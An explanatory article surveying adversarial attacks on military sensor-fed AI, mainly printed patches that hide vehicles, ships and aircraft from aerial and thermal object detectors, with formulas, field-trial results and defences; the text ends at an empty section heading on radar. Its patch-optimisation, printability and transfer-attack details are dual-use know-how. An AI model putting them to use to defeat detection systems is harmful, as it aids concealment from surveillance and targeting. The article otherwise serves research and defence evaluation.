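# Adversarial machine learning attacks on sensor-fed military AI

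## How sensor-fed AI works and how its input can be corrupted

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers supply labelled data, such as thousands of aerial photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs mostly match the labels. Armed forces have a use for such models because their cameras, radars and radio receivers collect far more data than people can look through. Sensor-fed AI systems use these models to interpret images, radar returns or radio signals. Anyone who can alter what the sensor records, or the data used to train the model, has some influence over the model's outputs.

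*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on machine learning to work from 1988 and to demonstrations against spam filters in 2004, neither of which involved weapons. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute attacks on neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition. Research then grew quickly, with more than 11,000 papers published between 2021 and July 2024.

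Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for the NATO-affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre, pointed out that AI and robots are most attractive on ground that the enemy holds or contests, because soldiers run the greatest risk there. The enemy also has the most control over that ground and has time to prepare it. However, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report published by the US research organisation RAND, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies, because such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out.

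All these attacks work without what the military calls kinetic effects, meaning physical force from shells, missiles or bombs. A printed pattern on a roof, or a few altered training images, leaves the drone, its camera and its computer intact and running, and only the output goes wrong. That wrong output can still lead to physical harm. In Alhajjar's example, an autonomous weapon mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones. A kinetic strike on those vehicles could follow.

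### One observation, from the scene to a decision

When a drone flies over a truck at the edge of a field, light from the truck reaches the drone's camera, and the sensor turns it into a grid of numbers, usually three brightness values per pixel for red, green and blue. Preprocessing software resizes or crops the grid, corrects it, and may compress it for a radio link. The model takes in the result and produces an output, a step that engineers call inference. A plain classifier gives the whole image one label. An object detector is more useful here because it both locates and labels objects. It outputs a box around the truck, the label "truck" and a confidence score. If the score clears a set threshold, tracking software links the detection to detections in earlier frames, and sensor fusion combines it with data from other sensors. Finally, a person reads a report, or a machine turns a camera,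 changes course or releases a weapon.

Zhang and colleagues based their study on a chain of this sort. In their scenario, a US force uses cameras, synthetic aperture radar (radar that builds a detailed image by combining echoes collected along the sensor's path) and intercepted signals to look for one valuable enemy asset. People can examine only a small share of the feeds, so AI examines them first, a fusion system compares the detections, and analysts review the positive ones. As a result, the analysts never see a truck that the software missed.

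An attacker can interfere with the system at nearly every stage. At the scene, they can paint a truck, fix a printed pattern to its roof or set out objects that reflect radar. They can also transmit their own signals to the sensor. An intruder on the network can alter the digital data before the model receives them. Long before the system is used, an attacker can tamper with the training images, or with the model on its way from a supplier. An attacker can also cause so many false alarms that the people reviewing them run out of time.

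The later stages can undo some of this. Zhang and colleagues considered an attack that hides a moving vehicle from a detector in 99 percent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still catch the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they thought was enough for good software to build a track. They assumed, as they acknowledge in a note, that errors in successive frames are independent. That assumption is generous, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same view, and a pattern that defeats the detector in one will probably defeat it in the next.

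### Kinds of attack and what they are for

An evasion attack alters the input to a model already in use, without changing the model. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In data poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker inserts or changes training data, and the model learns something false. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker, is present in the input. An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning must alter both the training data and the later input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both.

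Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, is an attack on a model's secrecy. The attacker sends the model many inputs and uses its outputs to build a copy that performs about as well at the same task. Attackers often want a copy because a good one lets them design evasion attacks almost as if they had the original. An enemy will seldom be able to query a military model, but might be able to extract one from a captured drone. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware that runs them.

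Whatever the method, the attacker usually wants one of three errors. Hiding an object produces a false negative, such as a truck that the detector misses. Inventing one produces a false positive, such as a truck reported in an empty field. Mislabelling causes the system to detect an object but misidentify it, as when an enemy fighter jet is classified as a bird, another of Alhajjar's examples. False negatives tend to go unnoticed, as the attacker intends. False positives take up reviewers' time until they start to ignore the software, though Zhang and colleagues observe that they also give the defender new examples to train against. The RAND team analysed only hiding and left deception for later work, so their reassuring conclusion applies to just one of the three aims.

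### Why small changes work

To mislead a model with a small change, the attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel. Training already supplies the tool. The training algorithm computes a loss, L, which is high when the model's output is far from the correct label, and then works out how L would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation can give the response to a small change in each pixel. This list of slopes, one per pixel, is the gradient, ∇L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

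x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and ε a small number that caps the change to any single pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel's value goes up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

A toy model shows how small changes to many pixels add up. A classifier looks at 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and labels the image "vehicle" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a clean picture of a truck scores 0.6. The attacker can change each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. They darken each pixel that has a positive weight and brighten each pixel that has a negative one. (This matches the formula, because a lower score means a higher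 loss for the label "vehicle", so the gradient points against the weights.) Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Over 10,000 pixels the total is 1.0, so the score drops from 0.6 to −0.4 and the classifier no longer labels the truck a vehicle.

If each pixel instead changes by the same amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel. The typical net shift is 0.0001 multiplied by the square root of 10,000, or 0.01, so the score stays close to 0.6. The aligned change has a hundred times the effect, even though no pixel changes by more. Aligned changes add up in proportion to the number of pixels, while random changes add up only in proportion to its square root, so for a million pixels the ratio is a thousand. This is why a model can cope with a grainy camera but still fail when the pixels change in an aligned way that nobody would notice.

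Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they share its weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Their experiments fit the argument. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent error got 99 percent wrong after the attack. A neural network misread 89.4 percent of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Both tests used a large ε of 0.25, which still left the digits readable to people. In one published example using a photograph, an ε of just 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

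The researchers also tested training as a defence. A network trained on random noise of the same size as the attack still misclassified between 86 and 90 percent of the attacked digits. One trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9 percent, though it still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. This adversarial training is still among the better defences, but it usually reduces accuracy on clean data. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still described building a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem.

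*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) compares the linear account with its rivals. One rival holds that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets among the possible images, scattered like the rational numbers among the reals. Another holds that models rely on features that do predict the label but break under tiny changes. Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the pockets when they raised ε gradually and got wrong answers over continuous ranges. They conceded that linearity did not explain every mistake that different models shared, and the account based on fragile features may well be true alongside theirs. The continuous ranges matter most to an attacker in the field because, if a roughly right direction is enough, an adversarial example has some chance of still working after being printed and exposed to rain.

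### What the attacker has to know

The fast gradient sign method uses the model's gradient, which an attacker needs the model to compute. An attacker with full knowledge of the target can mount a white-box attack. One who cannot see inside the model is limited to a black-box attack, and many attackers fall somewhere in between. Black-box attackers of civilian systems can often query the model and adjust their attack, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A military attacker cannot expect to run a thousand test images through an enemy's targeting software and see the results, so they depend more on transfer, in which an attack designed on one model also works on another. The attacker trains a stand-in model, designs an attack against it, and hopes that the real model makes the same mistake.

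Adversarial examples designed to fool one model often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues took examples designed on a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. The researchers suggested that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that is aligned with one model's weights is largely aligned with the other's.

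Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attack's success depends on what the attacker knows. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of about 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. They trained a target model to 73 percent accuracy and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

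| What the attacker knew | Accuracy left, from 73% |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equal classes is right 10 percent of the time. The white-box attack reduced the model's accuracy to slightly below that level, and the black-box attack reduced it to 18 percent. Total secrecy therefore preserved ten percentage points of accuracy, but the RAND team judged either result bad enough to disrupt operations. When the team blurred the black-box attacker's training images to imitate a different camera or resolution, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent.

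Two defences did poorly in the same test. The first split the training data, built several models and kept spares in case someone stole the one in use. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12 percent under the black-box attack, worse than the single model, because training on less data made them weaker. The second defence scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker could not copy. This weakened the attacks regardless of what the attacker knew, but it reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent because image models find patterns in neighbouring pixels.

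These results should not be generalised far. The target was a simple three-layer network, according to the report's notes (the main text gives it 64 hidden layers, which is hard to reconcile), and public models for CIFAR-10 do much better than 73 percent. The pictures are very uniform, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that even their uninformed attacker had built a model nearly identical to the target. An enemy who has never seen a classified sensor's imagery would not be able to match the target so closely. Most importantly, the attack was digital, and the attacker could change every pixel. The test is good evidence that secrecy alone is a weak defence for a small model, but it is little help in estimating the odds against a fielded system. The RAND team recommended that the Pentagon repeat such studies on its production models.

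### Getting the change to the model

A digital attack changes the data file directly, which assumes the attacker can alter the sensor's output. A physical attack uses an object, surface or signal that the sensor records. Much of the research literature covers digital attacks, and the success rates it reports for them leave out the hardest step, which is getting a real sensor to record the change the attacker intends.

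To deliver a digital attack in war, someone must first break into the network that carries the sensor data, and an intruder with that much access has other options. Zhang and colleagues set digital delivery aside for this reason. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, given cyber access, attacking the AI part of a system by conventional means is often more practical than a mathematical attack, and that many academic attacks may fail in real conditions. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing for the Air Force, follows the same reasoning and treats strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. An intruder may still prefer subtle changes to a crash, which would prompt repairs. A system that runs normally but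 misses a certain kind of truck may go on doing so for months, and the RAND team allowed that someone inside the network could alter data subtly while keeping their access.

An attacker who alters the physical scene needs no access to the target's computers, but cannot adjust every pixel the camera records. They can instead make a large change to the small part of the scene they control, for example with an adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern optimised to mislead a vision model. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles, under changing light, and despite distortion by the printer and the camera lens. Designers therefore optimise over many simulated views at once. In one well-known case, this method produced a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle.

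### Jamming, decoys, hacking and plain error

Several older ways of defeating a sensor produce results similar to those of an adversarial attack. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the trick depends on the model or would work as well on a person looking at the same data.

Jamming swamps a receiver with noise or stronger signals. It deprives everyone who relies on the receiver of information, and the jammer doesn't need to know anything about any model. The distinction between jamming and an attack on a model is less clear when the noise is mild, because it can make a model fail while people can still understand the signal. Zhang and colleagues added static to voice recordings, without optimising it against the speaker-recognition model they tested, and found that the model began to fail at noise levels where a listener could still follow the message.

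A decoy imitates a real object, so a good dummy tank should deceive human analysts as well as software. Some radar methods are borderline cases. A corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends radar pulses straight back, appears as a bright spot that can confuse a recognition model, but a human analyst can also see that somebody has put something there. A more capable transmitter can insert false information anywhere in a radar image and mislead both people and software. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy with such a transmitter has no reason to use only noise that would fool just an AI. This is perhaps the most awkward objection to the whole field, because it applies even if adversarial examples work.

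Hacking exploits flaws in software, passwords or networks. Vassilev and colleagues leave it to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies and limit their own to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Others see less of a difference. Comiter, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2019, classed a few pieces of tape on a stop sign as a cyberattack carried out with a physical object. CSET (2023), a policy centre at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop with Stanford that discussed how far standard cybersecurity processes can handle AI vulnerabilities. A software flaw can usually be patched. The nearest equivalent for the linear weakness described above is retraining, which protects better against the examples in the new training set than against new attacks.

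Sensor-fed AI can also make errors without an attacker. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car carried a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the impact, its software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber later altered the software to keep that record, and US investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision. The data log might have looked much the same if an enemy had caused the changes in classification deliberately.

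Attackers can also exploit ordinary weaknesses without mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The people who made those pages had cropped, masked or blurred the images instead of using gradients.

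## Printed patches against cameras in the air

The fast gradient sign method computes a change for a single image, but a printed patch has to work in every image an enemy drone might take of it, so designers optimise it over many simulated views. In digital tests, such patches often reduce a detector's accuracy to almost zero, but results from aerial field trials have been much more mixed.

### Computing a patch

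Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, set out to hide cars from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. They pasted a patch of random colours onto the cars in a set of aerial photographs and ran the detector. Using its gradient, they then adjusted the patch's pixels so that the detector's confidence fell a little, and left the detector's own weights alone. Many rounds of this lead towards a patch P that makes the following sum as small as possible:

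E[ max S(x, P, t) ] + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

In the first term, x is one of the photographs and t is a random choice of viewing conditions. S(x, P, t) is the set of objectness scores the detector gives when patch P appears in photograph x under conditions t. An objectness score is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a box contains an object. The optimiser targets the highest score (max) because one remaining box is enough to reveal a car. E is the expected value, here the average over all photographs and conditions.

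Engineers call this averaging "expectation over transformation." Du and colleagues varied the patch's size to simulate different camera distances, and its brightness and contrast to simulate different lighting. They also rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, added noise, and tried synthetic rain, snow and fog. The rotation only turns the patch within the image, as if the car had parked at a slight angle, so it does little to prepare the patch for a camera looking from the side.

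The second term, the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each patch pixel's colour to the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. The third term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalises fine speckle, which a printer or a distant camera would blur. The weights δ and γ set how much the two penalties count.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) used the same objective and varied γ, the weight on the smoothness penalty. In a digital test, the patch lowered objectness scores by an average of 33 percent with no smoothness penalty, 81 percent with γ at 1, and 47 percent with γ at 40, which produced an almost uniform colour. Some smoothness therefore helps the attacker even before printing.

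Restricting the colours can also help. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and limited their optimiser to the colours the printer had produced. They compared the resulting patch with one limited to a generic set of colours. The patch with the measured colours did better on three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and worse on two of four detectors. They tested two explanations, that the printer's palette was duller or that it was smaller, and found support for neither.

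Resolution is a harder limit. If a patch has R coloured cells across a width of s metres, and each image pixel covers g metres of ground, then each pixel blends

ρ = R · g / s

cells in each direction. In one example from Shrestha and colleagues, a decal 2 metres wide has 256 cells across and each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. The camera records the decal as a square about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel averages about seven cells in each direction. At twice the distance, with the same lens, the decal is only 18 pixels wide. Whatever misleads the detector must be coarse enough to survive this averaging.

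### RAND's Jeep

In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues used for RAND, the enemy has one valuable asset to hide. In the field trial, a Jeep Wrangler stood in for the asset. A drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (122 metres) as it drove around a desert property in California. The report describes attacks on three detectors, all built on the Faster R-CNN design. One was trained on satellite images, one on photographs taken from aircraft, and one on drone footage of a Humvee. The attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, including their weights.

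Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave a more technical account of the same trial in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector locates and labels objects. In the digital tests, the larger patch cut the aircraft-photo detector's mAP from 45 percent to 0 and the Humvee detector's from 71 percent to 2. The satellite detector scored only 5 percent on clean images, so the patch could not lower its score much.

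The Humvee detector apparently still drew a box around most of the Humvees, but it also drew so many false boxes that its precision collapsed. Its average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles it finds, only fell from 77 to 73 percent. The aircraft-photo detector's recall fell from 62 percent to 1 percent, though a patch of random colours of the same size alone reduced it to 38 percent.

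The printed patches did far worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, they disturbed the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres), where the Jeep showed up as two objects. Above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. Hartnett and colleagues examined 22 video sequences, most of them filmed largely at 400 feet, and couldn't find a frame in which a patch had worked as intended. Neither account describes a patch that hid the Jeep, and the two are compatible if detecting the Jeep as two objects counts as a disturbance but not as a success.

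The patches probably failed because they were printed too small. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across. The team printed it on a sheet 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide, about 40 times too small. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets still produced false detections, so printing itself had not ruined the patches. The team randomly resized only one patch while optimising it, by factors between 0.5 and 2, far short of the 40-fold difference, and it worked no better than the others.

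A less obvious problem is that the trial is weak evidence about patches that lower the detector's score for the vehicle underneath, as those of Du and colleagues do. The patches in the trial instead increased the detector's overall error, mostly by producing many false detections within the patch and sometimes by drawing attention away from nearby objects. Hartnett and colleagues conceded that putting such a patch on a vehicle the attacker wants to hide makes no practical sense, because it replaces one detection with several. They put it on the Jeep because this made it easy to film against many backgrounds, and they also laid patches on the ground along the route.

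Zhang and colleagues concluded that a working patch might have to be as large as a football field, which would limit the method to stationary targets. They compared their drone, which was at most about 0.4 kilometres from the Jeep, with a surveillance aircraft 250 kilometres from its target. But distance alone doesn't determine how large a patch must be, because an aircraft that can recognise a Jeep from 250 kilometres must have a lens that puts enough pixels on the Jeep, and some of those pixels will cover a patch on the roof. Their better argument is that the attacker controls neither the camera's angle nor its zoom, and so cannot know which scale to design for.

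The estimate that a patch with 99 percent success would still reveal a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent from one frame to the next. If they are, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds (300 frames) is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. If the patch instead works or fails for a whole second at a time, perhaps because the drone turns or the sun catches the roof, the detector still averages 0.3 detections a second, but they come in bursts of thirty, about 100 seconds apart. The chance of staying hidden for ten seconds then rises to about 90 percent. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour would travel an average of 46 metres between detections in the first case and about 1.4 kilometres between bursts in the second.

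Real errors probably fall somewhere between these two cases. When Shrestha and colleagues photographed a printed decal from seven positions, the detector's confidence fell by 0.150 from one position and by at most 0.011 from any of the others, which suggests that the decal's success depends on the viewpoint. Bursts of detections also work against the attacker, because thirty in a row are easier to confirm than one. The RAND calculation shows that a moving vehicle will eventually be visible, but not that tracking software could follow it.

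### Trials from lower heights

Du and colleagues had more success. They printed a 1.19 by 0.84 metre patch for a car's roof and three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, to lay on the ground around the car. They filmed from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone, both higher than the 100 feet at which RAND's patches stopped working. The strips lowered the objectness score of a car in a side street from 0.914 to 0.288. Roof patches lowered the scores of two parked cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. At the 0.5 detection threshold the team used to label its images, the detector would have missed all three cars.

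The attackers in this trial had nearly every advantage. They knew the detector's weights and optimised the patches directly against its objectness score. To do so they used 780 images of the street and 500 of the car park, taken beforehand at the test sites and from the same heights. A real attacker would need to know roughly where the enemy's drone was going to fly and what its camera would show. People protecting a guarded site that drones visit regularly could conceivably know this, but the crew of a moving vehicle rarely would.

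Woo and Lee (2026) report results for 7,351 frames, but they credit the table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and the scenes, heights and patch sizes match. Their paper is probably a fuller account of the same trial, not a second success. In the side street, roof patches reduced the average objectness score to between 20 and 34 percent of the average without a patch, and the strips reduced it to 43 percent in one case and 75 percent in another. In the car park, roof patches reduced it to between 21 and 75 percent. At 75 percent, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still average 0.67, well above the threshold.

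In the digital tests, the strips lowered objectness by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof patch. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lost this advantage outdoors because a small error in placing them changes how they line up with the car, while a roof patch moves with the car.

Woo and Lee's digital results also show that comparing a patch only with clean images can overstate the effect of its pattern. The detector's mAP was 56 percent on clean images and 6 percent with the optimised roof patch, but a patch of random colours also reduced it to 20 percent. Covering the roof therefore accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. Their objectness figures (a reduction of 73 percent, against 29 percent for random colours) support this better than their mAP figures do.

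Hartnett and colleagues argued that patches deserve to be taken seriously only if they work at least about as well as cheap alternatives such as ordinary camouflage. Shrestha and colleagues simulated roof decals on vehicles seen from the air, and consistently subtracted the effect of an unoptimised decal of the same size. Against four detectors, the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate, and between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from having any decal there at all.

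Segmentation models were easier to mislead, but only from close by. In simulation, attacks on the one model that the attacker had full access to succeeded 69 percent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, with the camera pointing almost straight down. The rate fell to 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 percent at 40 to 50, and 4 percent at 50 to 63. Averaged over all heights, the success rate also fell as the camera tilted, from 29 percent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

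The researchers then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them from distances that corresponded to flying heights. Within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle in all 21 patched photographs. This result puts the attack's true success rate below 13.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is consistent with the 12.1 percent that the simulation had predicted. That limit treats the photographs as independent, but they came from only seven positions. If each position counts once, the limit rises to 35 percent. The attack did succeed in another photograph, taken from closer than the simulated range.

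| Trial | Height | Camera or resolution | Attacker's knowledge | Amount of testing | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Up to 122 m, mostly 122 m | 1080p video, one sequence in 4K | Full, plus tests on detectors the patch was not made for | 22 sequences, one Jeep | No patch worked as intended |
| Du and colleagues | 40 m and 60 m | Video at 25 frames a second | Full, plus images of the site | 7,351 frames, three cars | Average score down to 20–75% of normal |
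| Shrestha and colleagues | Equivalent of 21–49 m | 5.6 cm per pixel in the design example | Full | 21 pairs of photographs, two models | 0 of 21 |

Both camps have drawn broader conclusions than the three trials support. A printed patch can reduce a detector's confidence when the camera is 40 to 60 metres up, if the attacker has the model and has rehearsed at the site. None of the trials shows a printed patch hiding a full-sized vehicle from a higher camera, or from a detector whose weights the attacker lacked.

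### Aircraft, ships and thermal cameras

Parked aircraft offer a large surface and stand still for long periods, so RAND's objection about moving targets doesn't apply to them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes patches that adapt to the target's size and are meant to hide aircraft from overhead detectors. *CBA* (2023) examines attacks that use the background around the target. Ground patterns must be placed carefully, as the strips in the side street showed, but this is much easier when an aircraft stays in one spot for a week.

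Work on ships has had to deal with changing water and weather. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) adjusts a patch's contrast, brightness and noise to match the scene, then scales and rotates it to fit the ship. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examines disguised uncrewed surface vessels. The attacker puts a square patch on the lower hull, with sides about 35 percent as long as the shorter side of the box around the vessel. The attacker designs the patch using two versions of the YOLO11 detector, and it is then tested on a different kind of detector that the attacker has never had access to. This black-box test is closer to wartime conditions than the white-box trials on cars.

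The boat patch can be designed either to hide the vessel from the detector or to make the detector report a harmless type. The study does not count a vessel as a success if the weather had already hidden it from the detector, a sensible rule that would also suit tests on land. The study also evaluates a defence that checks whether a vessel's motion fits its label. A patch may make the detector label an attack boat as a fishing boat, but the boat still has to approach its target, and a fishing boat that heads straight for a warship at high speed ought to raise an alarm.

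Thermal cameras were once a natural answer to printed patches. They record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, and *AdvDyn* (2026) points out that patches designed around visible colour are ineffective against them. Colour does affect temperature in sunlight, however. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, a paper whose first authors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, used this to design one patch for both kinds of camera. They describe the temperature T of a sunlit surface with the following equation:

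T = (αG / εσ + T_air⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the fraction of sunlight that the surface absorbs, G the strength of the sunlight, ε the surface's emissivity (how readily it gives off heat radiation), σ the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and T_air the air temperature, with temperatures in kelvins. Long and colleagues give α as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, an emissivity of 0.95 and air at 20°C, the equation gives 106°C for a black surface and 46°C for a white one. Real boards stay much cooler because the equation leaves out cooling by the air, but black areas still get hotter than white ones, and a thermal camera records the difference.

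The team printed colour gradients on foam boards and photographed them with visible-light and thermal cameras. They trained a small network to predict the infrared brightness of each colour, which let them optimise the colours against visible and thermal detection at once. For the physical tests, they put boards 1.2 metres square on car roofs and filmed them with two models of DJI drone. They report that the boards performed strongly across distances, angles and scenes.

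Long and colleagues write that the thermal pattern persists on cloudy days because sunlight is present in all weathers. But according to the equation, the patch should lose this pattern at night, when a drone operator most needs the thermal camera. G is then zero, so the term containing α vanishes and every colour settles at the temperature of the air.

Later designs avoid this by varying the material instead of the colour. Two surfaces at the same temperature look different to a thermal camera if one has a lower emissivity and so radiates less. *MEC-Patch* (2026) selects from a library of metals, plastics and coatings that records their emissivity and visible colour. It limits the patch to 30 percent of the box around the target. Its test data include 28,439 pairs of visible and infrared images taken from drones during the day and at night.

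The highest physical success rate for a thermal patch is 92.59 percent, which *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports for cold patches against pedestrian detectors. Its digital tests covered nine detectors and five sets of images. The patches rely on large, smooth cold areas, which should survive distance better than fine texture, but the figure can't simply be carried over from pedestrians to vehicles seen from a drone. Patches designed to work against both daylight and thermal cameras matter more for drones, because an operator who checks one image against the other may be looking at the same attack in both.

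### Defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence that exploits the patches' sensitivity to scale. A defender can enlarge or shrink each image before detection, run separate models trained for different scales, and combine the results. A patch that works at one scale will probably fail at another, and the disagreement can alert an analyst. This requires more computing for every frame, which is a burden on a small drone, and gives people more cases to review. If those demands are too great, the team recommends a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible scale, so that attackers have to build very large patches.

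It is uncertain how well this would work against a prepared attacker. RAND's printed patch failed even though its size was varied randomly during optimisation. Du and colleagues varied the size of their patches over a narrower range around the true size, and those patches worked. An attacker who expects several scales can optimise a patch for its average performance across all of them, though it would probably be somewhat weaker at each one.

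Adversarial training prepares the model itself. Its objective has two parts, one inside the other:

min over θ of E[ max over r in R of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

The model has weights θ, and x is a training image with the correct label y. R is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is again the loss. The inner part looks for the change r that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training images. For a defence against patches, R contains every colouring of a patch-sized area, in every place a patch might go.

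If the inner search takes ten gradient steps for each image, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Hartnett and colleagues used 150,000 steps for most of their patches, so a model trained against ten-step attacks may meet stronger ones in use. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and it gives little protection against changes outside R.

Retraining after an attack takes less work. Zhang and colleagues say it is often trivial to update a model against a patch that the defender has found. They estimate that engineers would need days to weeks to develop the fix, and that the software update would then take hours. The main weakness is the time needed to notice the attack, since a patch that hides a vehicle triggers no alarm.

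Certified defences aim to guarantee that no patch up to a stated size can change a classifier's answer. In one approach, the classifier labels narrow vertical strips of the image separately, and the label with the most votes wins. For an image 200 pixels wide, a strip 20 pixels wide can start at any of 200 positions if it wraps around at the edge. A patch 20 pixels wide touches 39 of these strips and can change only their votes. Suppose that 130 strips vote "truck" and 45 vote for the runner-up, "car". At worst, the patch moves 39 votes from truck to car, so truck still wins by 91 to 84 whatever the attacker prints.

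This guarantee requires 200 model evaluations per image, and the model has to recognise a truck from a strip that shows only part of it, which lowers its ordinary accuracy. The guarantee does not hold for a larger patch. Object detection is even harder to defend because the defence must protect every bounding box in a frame. A roof patch may take up a tiny part of an aerial image but cover a third of the vehicle, so a method that ignores the patch also ignores much of the evidence that a vehicle is there.

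Other defences try to find the patch and remove it. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that their decals, which have little fine detail, would be harder to find than the busy patterns usually used to test such defences, but they haven't tested this. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which found that how accurately a defence locates a patch doesn't reliably predict whether it restores detection.

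The most useful measure for a defender would be an aerial detector's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under the strongest attack testers can mount. The vehicle trials do not provide this measure. Shrestha and colleagues tested no defences, Woo and Lee excluded them from their study, and RAND's multi-scale system remained a proposal. Gains on handwritten digits, such as those Goodfellow and colleagues achieved with adversarial training, cannot replace tests on aerial detectors. To be useful, a robust accuracy figure would have to be reported with the patch size, the resolution, the attacker's knowledge and the score for a plain sheet of the same size.

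The US military has paid for tools that could produce such figures. Its research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) with researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. According to NDTV, which drew on a DARPA statement, they released training materials, a virtual testbed called Armory for repeatable evaluations of defences, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patch attacks on object detectors. *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* (Miller, 2022) presented the tools as a way for developers to learn defensive techniques and test their own products. Attackers can also use them. Hartnett and colleagues used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to build both the detectors and the patches for the Jeep trial.

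## False returns against radar target recognition

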